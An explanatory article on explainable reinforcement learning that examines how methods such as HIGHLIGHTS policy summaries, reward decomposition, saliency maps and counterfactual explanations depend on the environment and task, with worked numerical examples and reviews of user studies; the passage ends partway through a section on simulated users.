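# How the usefulness of explanations for reinforcement learning agents depends on the environment and the task

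## Reinforcement learning agents, explanations and what makes an explanation useful

Explainable reinforcement learning is artificial intelligence research aimed at making the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game or a driving simulator, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In most current systems, what the agent learns is stored in the weights of a neural network, which a person cannot read. Researchers have therefore built tools that present more legible information, such as a few clips of the agent at decisive moments, a bar chart of the rewards it expects, a map of the parts of the screen that most affected its choice, or a sentence in plain English. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace the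 interest in such tools to a programme of DARPA, the United States military's research agency.

Experiments with users suggest that the usefulness of an explanation tool depends on the environment and the task. A summary that helps users in one game may add nothing in another, and a chart that answers one question about an agent may not help with the next.

### A driving agent in numbers

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained several agents to drive a car on a simulated multi-lane highway. A simplified version of one agent, nicknamed the Good Citizen, illustrates the basic concepts. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation (here as an array of 25 numbers). It then takes one of five actions: move a lane left, move a lane right, speed up, slow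 down or carry on. The environment returns a reward and a new state. The Good Citizen earns 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. It loses 3 points if it crashes, which also ends the drive.

Suppose the car is one lane away from the right-most lane, with three steps left to drive. Suppose also that the 8 points arrive at every step the car spends in the right-most lane, and that traffic there leaves no room to accelerate. Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones, so multiply by a discount factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. If the agent moves right at once, it earns 3 + 8 = 11 points, then 8, then 8 again:

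11 + 0.9 × 8 + 0.81 × 8 = 24.68

If it speeds up first and moves right one step later, the sum is smaller:

1 + 0.9 × 11 + 0.81 × 8 = 17.38

These two totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action and follows its policy from then on. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A common rule is to take the action with the highest Q-value, which here means moving right. In symbols, Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …], where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

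Real agents use a neural network to estimate the Q-values from experience instead of working out this sum. For the highway agents, that experience was 2,000 practice drives. What an agent "expects" is only this estimate, which can be wrong.

A bystander who sees the car move right learns little about why. The agent might value the right-hand lane, or it might collect points for changing lanes. The lane matters more here, since it accounts for 21.68 of the 24.68 points, while the change accounts for 3. Another agent in the same study, Fast and Furious, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for a lane change and 1 for the right-most lane, and it would also sometimes move right. One of the main purposes of explanations is to help people tell such agents apart.

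### Local and global, built in and added later

The split of 24.68 points into two amounts is a local explanation because it concerns one decision in one state. A reel of clips from many drives is a global explanation because it shows how the agent behaves in general. The split doesn't show how the car behaves in a traffic jam. The reel does, but it doesn't give the reasons for that behavior.

Explanations also differ in when they arise. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) uses the standard terms "intrinsic" for an explanation that comes from a model people can interpret as it stands, and "post-hoc" for one produced after the agent has finished learning. Septon and colleagues count reward decomposition, which splits Q-values into named parts, as intrinsic because the designer has to divide the reward before training and the agent then learns a separate estimate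 for each part. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced an action, is usually post-hoc.

The difference matters for trust because a post-hoc explanation may not match the computation that produced the action. Milani and colleagues are particularly wary of systems that learn to comment on an agent's moves by imitating human commentary, since the comments can be plausible but invalid, in which case any trust they create is unfounded.

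The categories overlap. A person can follow a policy written as a small decision tree branch by branch, so the tree explains both each action and the behaviour as a whole. Milani and colleagues classify such trees as explanations of single actions, while Saulières classifies them as explanations of the policy.

### What "useful" means in a user study

An explanation can be faithful to the agent and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers can compute fidelity, the degree to which an explanation matches the agent's real choices, without recruiting anyone, but they need people to measure usefulness. In the stricter user studies, an explanation is useful if people who have it do some task better than people who have no explanation or only a simple baseline. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) calls this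 property actionability and defines it as the ability of an explanation to affect or change human behaviour. The paper groups the possible tasks under two purposes, debugging an agent and working alongside one.

The most familiar debugging task is to predict the agent's next action. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), crowd workers did this for an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. The answer is easy to check, but Gyevnar and Towers list several weaknesses. Participants may get the answer right by guessing, and the format suits environments with few actions. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting one correctly is little evidence that a participant understands its larger plan. Finally, the explanation may not mention the next action, even when a real user would want it to.

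In goal identification, users judge what an agent is trying to achieve over the long term. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with four different reward functions, one of which rewarded losing a life as fast as possible. They then asked 100 participants which goal an agent was pursuing. The researchers knew the right answer because they had set the reward, but they had to train a new agent for every goal.

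Septon and colleagues used a finer-grained task in which participants ranked the agent's preferences. Participants saw pairs of reward components, such as high speed and the right-hand lane, and decided which one the agent put first or whether it was indifferent. Their score was the share of correct comparisons. Determining the correct answers takes care because an agent's priorities can depend on more than the size of each reward. In Pacman, each ordinary pill earns little, but the labyrinth holds so many that an agent may concentrate on them. The researchers had to watch several full games and examine the Q-values before they could determine what each agent preferred.

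Some studies ask participants which of two agents would do better or which is safe to use, which is close to a decision a buyer or regulator might face. However, participants can answer correctly by spotting one agent's blunders, without understanding either agent. Other studies ask participants to find the conditions under which an agent's behaviour changes. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen graduate students tried to identify the event that made a driving agent switch from one policy to another. In some of the tasks, the agent switched to trying to hit other cars.

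When a person and an agent act together, the natural measure of an explanation's usefulness is joint performance, such as the team's score in a collaborative game. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), the groups with explanations improved faster on average but did not reach a higher peak score, so whether the explanations were useful depends on whether one measures how fast the groups improved or their peak score. A team may also score well even if its human member ignores the explanation.

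An explanation can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a sentence that states the agent's next action would make that action trivial to predict. But when Towers and colleagues gave participants such a sentence and asked them to identify the agent's goal, 28.7% of the answers were right, compared with 25% for guessing.

An easier alternative is self-report, in which participants rate their confidence, understanding or satisfaction, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants' ratings of how easily they could identify the goals and how well they understood the explanations did not correlate with their accuracy. With the sentence about the next action, accuracy even fell as confidence rose. Septon and colleagues found no difference in confidence or satisfaction between their highway groups, although the groups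 with reward charts had answered more questions correctly. Gyevnar and Towers add that ratings depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. Ratings therefore cannot replace tests of what users can do, but Gyevnar and Towers still see a place for them as a record of what people prefer. Preference matters because a user who dislikes a chart may stop opening it.

Neither kind of evidence is plentiful. Milani and colleagues drew a representative sample of 49 papers on explainable reinforcement learning from 92 candidates and found user studies in only 12, about a quarter. They complained that some of those studies asked only whether people believed the explanations were useful. Wells and Bednarz had already noted a lack of user studies in a 2021 review of 25 works. Saulières's newer and much larger survey, with a cutoff of 2024, counted 55 user studies among 238 papers, or 23%.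 Milani and colleagues chose their papers differently from Saulières, so comparing the two surveys gives only weak evidence about a trend, but it shows no sign of improvement. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers with human validation at 0.7%. That figure rests on a keyword search of titles and abstracts, which will miss studies described in other words, and it is not comparable with the figures from the two surveys.

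### Taking "complexity" and "context" apart

When an explanation helps in one environment and not in another, authors often attribute the difference to the environment's complexity. Complexity covers at least five properties. The first is the number of states. The highway agent's input is 25 numbers, while the Pacman agent's is the pixels of a screen. The second is the dynamics, or how one state leads to the next, including what other cars or ghosts do. The third is the reward structure. Septon and colleagues' Pacman agents received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for each ghost eaten in succession and −10 for dying, before the researchers reweighted these amounts to give each agent its own preferences. The fourth is the delay between an action and its consequences. A power pill gives 5 points at once, but the larger rewards it makes possible come only when Pacman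 catches a ghost. The fifth is behavioural range, or how many clearly different ways of behaving the environment allows.

The number of states in an environment can grow without much change in the ways an agent can behave. For example, widening a highway to forty lanes adds an enormous number of states but hardly changes the ways of driving on it.

The distinction matters because some properties may make an explanation more useful while others make it less useful. Milani and colleagues warn that summaries made of important moments become harder to interpret as environments grow more complex, because the clips may be so far apart in time that a viewer cannot see how they fit together. That argument concerns long episodes, whereas a wide behavioural range could have the opposite effect, because a well-chosen clip can then reveal more. Someone who knows only that an environment is "complex"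 cannot tell which effect to expect.

Task context includes what the user must do with the explanation, how much time they have to do it, and what they already know about the environment and about reinforcement learning. An engineer tracing yesterday's crash and a passenger with two seconds to take the wheel could find the same chart useful to quite different degrees.

We found no user study that scores its environments on any of these properties and relates the scores to the benefit of an explanation. Studies more often simply assert that their environments are suitable. *xSRL* (2024), which tested explanations of safe and unsafe agents on 270 participants, justified its navigation task by saying it had "a sufficient level of complexity" for people to concentrate on safety. The closest thing to a systematic design is an experiment proposed in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better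 Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021). It separates reward, feature, environment and situational complexity, and uses four domains to cover a broad range of them, from a simple grid world to a navigation task in which the participant must also monitor a second robot. The paper hypothesises that explanations that describe the reward directly should work better where the first three kinds of complexity are low, and that explanations that show behaviour should work better where they are high, but it reports no results.

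Researchers can measure or manipulate complexity. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, characterised environments by how well a population of simple and complicated policies performs in them, with no human participants. *Credit Assignment* (2023) varied the complexity of decisions in grid worlds, which changed how people behaved. In the simple worlds, they tended to walk in a straight line from the start, which happened to be where the best targets were. The experiment included no explanations, so it doesn't show whether the same change would make an explanation more or less helpful.

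### Two conjectures from 2022

Septon and colleagues compared HIGHLIGHTS, a policy summary made of the states where the choice of action matters most according to the agent's Q-values, with a summary of randomly drawn states. HIGHLIGHTS beat the random summary in Pacman but not in the highway environment, whereas reward decomposition helped in both. They suspected that the highway environment gave agents too few ways to differ. For later work, they conjectured that the usefulness of policy summaries may depend on the range of behaviours an environment permits, and that the usefulness of reward decomposition may depend on whether the reward divides into components that mean something to users. They also suggested that the summaries' weak results might have a different cause, since a task about preferences may have suited the reward charts too well.

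Comparing these two environments cannot show whether the environment itself changed how useful the explanations were, because much else differed between them. The Pacman agents had a different network and training run. Their summaries contained five scenes, while the highway summaries contained eight. The rule for picking important states compared the best action with the worst on the highway and with the second best in Pacman, where it also filtered out similar scenes. The reward chart covered every available action on the highway but only the chosen action in Pacman. The participants were also different people, and they answered questions about pills and ghosts in Pacman and about lanes and speed on the highway.

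Familiarity with the task also makes explanations harder to evaluate. Many people have played Pacman and already have a sense of what a sensible player does. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) had all fourteen participants work on both a driving task and a StarCraft II task, because knowing one of them beforehand could distort the results. This guards against mistaking familiarity with one task for the merit of a method, but it does not show which property of the environment made the method work.

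The conjecture about summaries would be hard to test even if a researcher stayed within a single game and changed one thing at a time. Behavioural range is a property of what agents do, so widening it requires different agents, and the differences between them may be easier to see whatever explanation is used. The conjecture about reward components can partly be tested more cleanly, because a researcher can keep the same agent and chart and replace clear component names with obscure ones. Dividing the reward differently would require retraining the agent, because it learns separate estimates for each component.

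## How the main explanation methods work and what they need from an environment

Septon and colleagues formed their conjectures after seeing their results. We can also work out from how a method works when it should have something to show a user. For example, a summary of high-stakes moments can only help if some moments carry higher stakes than others. This reasoning yields only predictions, because people may misread an explanation that contains the right information, or manage well without one.

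### HIGHLIGHTS

Watching a self-driving car sit in traffic for an hour teaches a viewer very little. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore proposed a program that searches an agent's play for high-stakes decisions. They give the example of a driver choosing where to turn. In a city, the choice hardly matters if the next turn leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a highway exit can cause a long delay. The importance of a state is the gap between the best and the worst Q-value available in it:

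I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose an agent has three actions. In one state their Q-values are 10, 9.8 and 9.7, so the importance is 0.3. In another they are 10, 2 and −5, so the importance is 15. The best action is worth 10 in both states, but the importance differs because the formula measures how much the agent could lose by a mistake, not how well it is doing. If ghosts have cornered Pacman and every action is worth −50, the importance is 0, so the summary is more likely to include the earlier moment when Pacman could still escape.

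In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran each agent through 50 games and computed the importance of every state. It kept the five highest-scoring states found so far. A single state means little out of context, so the program saved each one as part of a clip of 40 states, ten of them after the important one. To prevent the clips from overlapping, it left a gap of 50 states before it considered another important state.

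Selecting states by importance helps little when all states are about equally important. If every state in an environment has an importance between 0.3 and 0.4, the top five are barely more important than five random ones. Small errors in the agent's Q-values could then determine which states are included in the summary.

The selection should also gain little where decisive states are common, because a frequency-sampled summary will contain some of them anyway. Suppose one state in 1,000 is decisive and these states occur at random during play. Five random clips of 40 states cover 200 states, so the chance that they include at least one decisive state is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If one state in 100 is decisive, the chance is about 87%. The first prediction is therefore that HIGHLIGHTS has its largest advantage where the stakes are uneven and high-stakes moments are rare.

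Even a decisive moment may not distinguish one agent from another. Take the Good Citizen again, one lane away from the right-most lane with three steps left, where moving right is worth 24.68 points. On an open road, its worst action is to move left, because it then needs two steps to come back:

3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 11 = 14.61

The importance is 10.07. If a slow car is directly in front, so that carrying on causes a crash, the worst action is worth −3, the penalty for crashing, and the importance rises to 27.68. HIGHLIGHTS will therefore tend to choose near-collisions. But all four of Septon and colleagues' highway agents lost points and all their later rewards when they crashed, so all four had reason to dodge, and clips of them dodging may look much alike. In Pacman, the decisive moments include chances to eat a power pill or chase a ghost, and agents with different rewards have reason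 to treat those chances differently. If this is right, the range of behaviour across the whole environment matters less than the range within the states that the formula selects.

Amir and Amir suggested that clips of states in which two agents act differently might better serve a user who wants to compare them. They also warned that people may give specific events too much or too little weight unless the summary conveys how often such events happen. HIGHLIGHTS should therefore help with questions about what an agent does when much is at stake, but random clips should do at least as well for a question such as which lane the car usually drives in.

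The method also relies on the agent's own Q-values to identify important states. An agent that has never learned that ghosts are dangerous will assign similar Q-values to approaching a ghost and running from it. The state will then seem unimportant, and the summary may omit the agent's worst fault. This is a problem for debugging, because users most need a summary when the agent performs badly.

#### Similar clips and redundant actions

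The most important moments in a game may all be of one kind, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. To make summaries more diverse, Amir and Amir developed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new candidate only with the most similar clip already in the summary. Suppose a full summary includes a narrow escape that scores 15, and its least important clip, a choice about a power pill, scores 6. If the program then finds another narrow escape that scores 12, the basic algorithm would replace the power pill clip, since 12 is more than 6. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare the new escape with the old one and discard it, since 12 is less than 15. The variant should help most in environments that have several kinds of decisive situation, one of which outscores the rest.

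To do this, the program needs a measure of how similar two states are. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, adapted the method to agents that play the Atari version of Ms. Pacman from screen pixels. They compared the screens pixel by pixel and skipped states too similar to those already in the summary. This measure is crude, since two screens can differ in many pixels just because Pacman has eaten more pills in one of them.

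Huber and colleagues also had to change the importance formula. In the simpler Pacman that Amir and Amir used, the agent had at most four moves, but the Atari version has nine actions: four straight moves, four diagonal moves and doing nothing. Many of these actions overlap. "Left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, so an agent can ignore one of them completely. Two of the three agents that Huber and colleagues trained were clearly biased against certain actions. The Q-value of an action that the agent hardly ever tries is based on almost no experience, so it may be arbitrarily low.

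Suppose the Q-values in a state are 10, 9.9 and 0, where the 0 belongs to a neglected diagonal move. Subtracting the worst value from the best gives 10, which makes a routine state look decisive. Huber and colleagues instead subtracted the second-best value from the best, which gives 0.1 here.

The new formula can miss important states when two actions are equally good. Suppose a ghost is approaching from the right and the agent can save itself with either "left" or "up-left". Both are worth 10, and every other action is worth −50. Best minus worst gives 60, but best minus second-best gives 0, so the summary leaves out a state where the agent's action determines whether it survives. Redundant actions can make importance scores too high under one formula and too low under the other, depending on whether the agent has learned that the actions are equivalent. Anyone applying HIGHLIGHTS to a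 new environment first needs to check the list of actions for redundancy.

### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition began as a way to make agents learn faster. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a separate value estimate for each part of its reward. Each part typically depends on only some features of the state, which makes it easier to learn alone. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, then used the separate estimates to explain an agent's choices. If the reward is a sum of components, so is the Q-value:

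Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The components can share the early layers of the neural network, but each has its own output. Septon and colleagues' highway agents had three outputs, one each for lane changes, speeding up and the right-most lane. For each action, the agent adds up the outputs, and it takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose that a car can either stay in the right-hand lane or overtake, and that its reward has three components:

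| Expected reward from | Stay | Overtake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Right-hand lane | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| Crashes | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Q-value (total) | 11 | 7 | +4 |

The Q-values alone show that the agent prefers to stay, by 4 points. The components show that it gives up 5 points of speed in return for 7 points from the lane and a smaller expected loss from crashes. Another agent could have the same Q-values, 11 and 7, because it expects overtaking to end badly and gets nothing from the right-hand lane. That agent might overtake on an empty road.

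Juozapaitis and colleagues draw the differences as bars. Because some rewards have many parts (the one for the video game Dota 2 has more than ten), they also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. Its core is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. In the example, the disadvantages add up to 5 and the lane alone contributes 7, so the explanation says only that the lane outweighs speed. It leaves out the crash component, although a passenger might care about that most.

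#### When there is nothing to split

In a game where the agent receives 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing else, the reward has a single component. The chart then has one bar for each action, and the bar's height is the action's Q-value, so it adds nothing to the Q-values.

The designer could count winning and losing as two components, but this doesn't help either if the game has no draws and later rewards aren't discounted. A Q-value of 0.4 then always means an estimated 70% chance of winning, so the bars can only be 0.7 and −0.3. If draws are possible, the split adds a little information, because a Q-value of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing. HIGHLIGHTS needs only the Q-values, so it could still find the decisive moves in such a game. Win-or-lose games are therefore a good place to test whether the two methods depend on different properties of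 the environment.

A designer can also split a Q-value by when the agent expects to collect each reward, as in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025). For the Good Citizen, moving right immediately brings 11, 7.2 and 6.48 discounted points over the three steps, while speeding up first brings 1, 9.9 and 6.48. The user can see that speeding up first earns 10 fewer points in the first step and 2.7 more in the second. In a win-or-lose game, where the reward has no components to split, the same method could still show how soon the agent expects to win.

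*TalkToAgent* (2025) combines the two splits. It uses a language model to identify the components in the reward function's code and rewrite the code to return each one separately. This could spare designers some work, but it can't split a reward that has only one component.

It also matters that the parts mean something to the user, as Septon and colleagues require. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft, Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the reward into eight parts. Four covered crashing, landing safely and two kinds of fuel use. The other four were shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as points for being closer to the landing pad. The charts showed that the shaping rewards determined almost all of the agents' decisions, while the rewards for the real task had hardly any influence. An engineer would want to know this, but a layperson who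 asks why the spacecraft fired its engine may not learn much from a bar for the velocity penalty.

Reward decomposition should therefore help most when the reward has several parts that the user understands and that favor different actions. It should also suit questions about an agent's priorities better than questions about its skill. It should help less in states where one action is better on every component, because the chart then shows no trade-off and the minimal sufficient explanation is empty.

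#### Bars that add up and still mislead

The components that an agent adds up to choose its actions can each be wrong because of how the agent learns them. The learning rule estimates an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, which depends on what the agent will do there. Van Seijen and colleagues' rule calculates each component's estimate as if the agent will next take the action that is best for that component alone.

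Suppose the agent will soon have to choose between a path to 10 points of gold and a path to 15 points of treasure. If we ignore discounting, the gold component has a value of 10 and the treasure component a value of 15. These add up to 25, although the agent can collect at most 15. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this kind of overestimate in a small grid world, where their agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the gold component still included gold that the agent would supposedly collect later.

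Under the alternative rule they recommend, the program first finds the action with the highest total and then uses that action for every component. In the example, gold gets 0 and treasure gets 15. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the components then converge to their correct values, at least when the agent stores its estimates in a table rather than a neural network. The difference between the two rules can make an explanation badly wrong. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), which compares similar rules, describes the difference between them as slight, and that may be fair for some learning tasks.

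Septon and colleagues updated each component separately, as van Seijen and colleagues had done. They checked that a highway agent trained this way collected about as much reward as an ordinary one. This suggests that the split did not make the driving worse, but it doesn't show that each bar was an accurate forecast. The bars are faithful in the sense that they show the numbers the agent adds up when it chooses an action, but they could mislead a user who takes them as a prediction of what the agent will collect.

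### Saliency maps

A saliency map needs neither a divided reward nor special training, so engineers can add one to an existing agent. Perturbation methods, one of several kinds, compute the map by hiding part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. If "left" has a Q-value of 10 on the full screen, 4 with the ghost hidden and 9.9 with a distant pill hidden, then the ghost scores 6 and the pill 0.1. Repeating this across the screen produces a heat map.

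Huber and colleagues describe versions that blur a patch of the screen instead of blanking it out, and others that hide whole objects. These methods don't depend on the structure of the model, but they can be less precise than methods designed for a particular kind of network. They can also produce artefacts, because a screen with a blank patch may be unlike anything the agent met in training. Part of the change in the Q-value may then come from the unfamiliar image rather than the missing ghost.

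Relevance propagation works backwards through the network. It starts with the Q-value of the action being explained and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer. It then divides each neuron's share among that neuron's own inputs, and so on, until every pixel has a share. Under one common rule, the shares are proportional to the positive contributions. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 6, 2 and −3 from three inputs. The positive contributions sum to 8, so the first input gets 6/8 of 10, or 7.5, the second gets 2.5 and the third gets nothing. The shares in each layer add up to the original Q-value, but the resulting map doesn't show the evidence against the action.

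Huber and colleagues found the maps from this rule too diffuse. For most of the layers that process the image, they instead assigned everything to the largest contributor, so the shares in the example become 10, 0 and 0. For the same Ms. Pacman agent and screen, the common rule highlighted nearly all the objects in the game, while the selective rule mainly highlighted the area around Pacman. A user who sees only one of these maps can't tell how much of its focus comes from the agent and how much from the rule.

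Similar methods exist for agents whose input is a list of numbers. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) builds its explanations from individual features of the state, such as a vehicle's velocity. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a result among its contributors by assigning each one the average amount it adds across all the orders in which they could join. *TalkToAgent* uses an approximation of Shapley values designed for neural networks to estimate how much each feature contributes to an action's value.

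#### Does the map reflect the agent?

Researchers have no direct way to confirm that a saliency map matches what a network has learned, but they can check whether the map depends on the learned weights at all. They replace the weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. If the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Huber and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 states of Ms. Pacman. Their maps depended on the learned weights, but too little on those of the last layers, which turn the features extracted from the image into Q-values. They concluded that their maps do not discriminate between actions, so a map for "left" may look much like a map for "right". This is a serious limitation for a user who wants to know why the agent went left. Huber and colleagues point out that methods that do discriminate often have other drawbacks,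 such as producing noisy maps or leaving some layers out of the analysis.

The way researchers display a map can remove more information. Huber and colleagues rescaled each state's maps to give the most relevant point a value of 1, so brightness can't show whether the ghost mattered more in one state than in another. Their agents chose a new action only every fourth frame, so the maps on the frames in between were blends that did not correspond to any decision.

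#### From where to why

Even a perfectly faithful map would show what influenced the agent but not why it mattered. It could highlight a ghost both for an agent that avoids ghosts and for one that earns most of its points from eating them, and the user would have to work out the difference from what Pacman does next. Septon and colleagues similarly note that laypeople often find it hard to infer how the highlighted information affects a decision.

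Saliency maps should therefore help with questions about which objects an agent uses or ignores, for example when an engineer suspects that it has never learned to notice power pills. They should work better when the input contains a few well-separated objects than when everything of interest is close to the player, because most people would expect any agent's map to highlight the area around Pacman. They should add little to a recording of the agent's play for questions about its goals and priorities.

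### Counterfactual explanations

People often give counterfactual explanations, such as "The robot would have gone straight ahead if nobody had been standing in the way." Saulières notes that methods for producing them are under-represented in explainable reinforcement learning. Some of these methods change the state until the agent acts differently. Others keep the state the same, make the agent take a different action and show what follows.

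#### Altered states

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) defines the task of altering states as changing a state s as little as possible to produce a state s′ in which the agent chooses a specified different action a′. In one example, Pacman does not take the fastest path to a pill, perhaps because it is avoiding a ghost or because it hasn't recognised the shortest path. In the altered state, the ghost is gone and Pacman heads straight for the pill, which suggests that the ghost was the reason. A saliency map might have highlighted the ghost, but it would not have shown that Pacman takes the fastest path without the ghost.

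To generate such pictures, they sort the states from the agent's play into groups according to the action it chose. They then train a network to turn a state from one group into a state that could belong to another, as image software can turn a horse into a zebra without changing the background. They train it to produce a state that looks like a real screen from the game, leads to the desired action, and can be translated back into the original.

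The network learns the second goal from a model that imitates the agent, so it can fail, but anyone can check for this by feeding the altered state to the real agent and seeing what it does. The method also needs plenty of examples of each action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues made a fifth of the agent's moves random to reach more varied states, but left the states with random moves out of the training data. They then removed duplicates and balanced the number of examples of each action. They also removed the diagonal moves from Ms. Pacman, because the effect of these moves varies with the situation and would have been hard to explain to participants.

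Altered states should be most useful when the screen consists of a few recognisable objects and changing one of them is enough to change the action. They should be less informative when two actions are nearly tied. If the Q-values are 10 and 9.9, a meaningless change to a few pixels may change the action, and the user will look for meaning in those pixels. A single altered state also shows only one change that would have led to a different action. Pacman might equally have taken the direct path if the ghost had been blue or a little further away.

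#### Outcomes of another action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, a method that shows users what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. COViz simulates the agent taking its second-best action in a given state and then following its usual policy for a fixed number of steps. In the highway studies, this was seven steps, and users saw the real car alongside a red rectangle representing the car that took the second-best action.

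COViz can produce such a pair for every state, so the program has to choose which pairs to put in a summary. It compares the values of the two states in which the paths end:

importance = |V(end of the real path) − V(end of the alternative path)|

V is the total future reward the agent expects from a state if it follows its policy.

In the Good Citizen example, the second-best action is to speed up, which is worth 17.38 against 24.68 for moving right. Suppose the drive continues for seven more steps. The alternative car speeds up, moves right one step later, and soon both cars are driving in the right-most lane. If their final situations are the same, the importance is 0, even though the detour lost 7.30 points along the way. The two clips differ only briefly, so this kind of explanation should show little about the consequences of a choice when the agent can easily undo a deviation.

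Such a clip might still hint at the agent's aim, since a car that heads for the right-most lane after every detour probably values that lane. But choices the agent can't undo, such as passing an exit or using a power pill too early, should show the user far more.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in choosing the number of steps. Clips that are too short end before the difference between the two actions appears, while in longer clips later events increasingly shape what the user sees. Environments with long delays are therefore a problem. If a mistake does its damage after twenty steps but the clips end after seven, the value estimates at step seven may already reflect the coming damage. The pair then scores highly and enters the summary, even though the user sees no difference in outcome between the clips.

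COViz also has the problem with redundant actions. If the best action is "left" and the second-best is "up-left", the two paths may be identical. Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative, but COViz can also use the worst action or one that the user picks. In Ms. Pacman, the user's choice would probably be more informative than the agent's second-best action.

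Finally, the program has to return to the same state after trying the alternative, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road. Where other cars or ghosts move at random, each clip also shows only one of many possible outcomes, so a user may blame the action for bad luck. Showing the outcomes of another action should therefore help most in environments that a computer can replay, where the consequences of a choice appear within a few steps and the agent can't easily reverse them.

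## Simulated users and the way people generalise from examples

HIGHLIGHTS selects states by how much the agent could lose in them, without considering how a user will interpret the clips. A summary shows only a few of the situations an agent can meet, so the user has to infer what the agent would do in the others. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied how people make these inferences in two environments, and whether a summary helps more when it matches how they reason.

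### Copying actions or inferring rewards

Lage and colleagues considered two models of a user. Under imitation learning, the user looks for a similar state in the summary and expects the agent to do the same thing again. Under inverse reinforcement learning, the user infers the agent's rewards from its actions, then works out how an agent with those rewards would act in other states.

The delivery robot in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) shows the difference. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud, but the user doesn't know the mud penalty. If the robot takes two extra steps to go around a patch, an imitator will expect a detour the next time it meets mud. Someone who infers rewards will conclude that the penalty is at least 2 points, since otherwise the robot would have walked through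 the mud. If the robot then crosses another patch because going around would take four extra steps, this user can conclude that the penalty is at most 4 points. They can then predict that the robot will accept a one-step detour and refuse a five-step one, although the summary showed neither case.

In general, every action the agent takes puts a limit on what its rewards can be. If the agent chose action a in state s over some other action a′, then

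w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) is the amount of each feature, such as mud or steps, that the agent expects to meet after taking action a, with later amounts discounted. The weights w are the points each feature is worth. The detour gives −w(mud) + 2w(step) ≥ 0. With w(step) = −1, w(mud) must be −2 or lower.

To build a summary for a user who infers rewards, Lage and colleagues' program looks for a few trajectories, or runs of consecutive actions, whose inequalities together constrain the rewards as tightly as the whole policy would. They fixed the summary's length in advance, so if these trajectories didn't fill it, the program chose the rest at random.

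For an imitator, the program links all states in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. The actions in the summary then spread along the links to the states that the summary leaves out. The program adds one state at a time to the summary, each time picking the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

A summary for a user who infers rewards can look quite different from one for a user who imitates the agent. Once the first user has seen the agent take a two-step detour around mud, they learn nothing new from seeing another. A second detour could still help the imitator if the surroundings look different.

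### Simulations in three domains

Before they recruited anyone, Lage and colleagues let programs play the part of the user. One program imitated, the other inferred rewards, and each tried to reconstruct the agent's policy from both kinds of summary. They used three domains:

- a 9 by 9 grid world whose tiles came in five types, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points
- a 6 by 7 Pac-Man grid with a single food pellet, walled in on three sides, and one ghost that always moved towards Pac-Man
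- a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six measurements of a patient and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

The main measure was accuracy, the share of states outside the summary for which the program predicted the right action. A second measure compared the reward that the original and reconstructed policies would collect.

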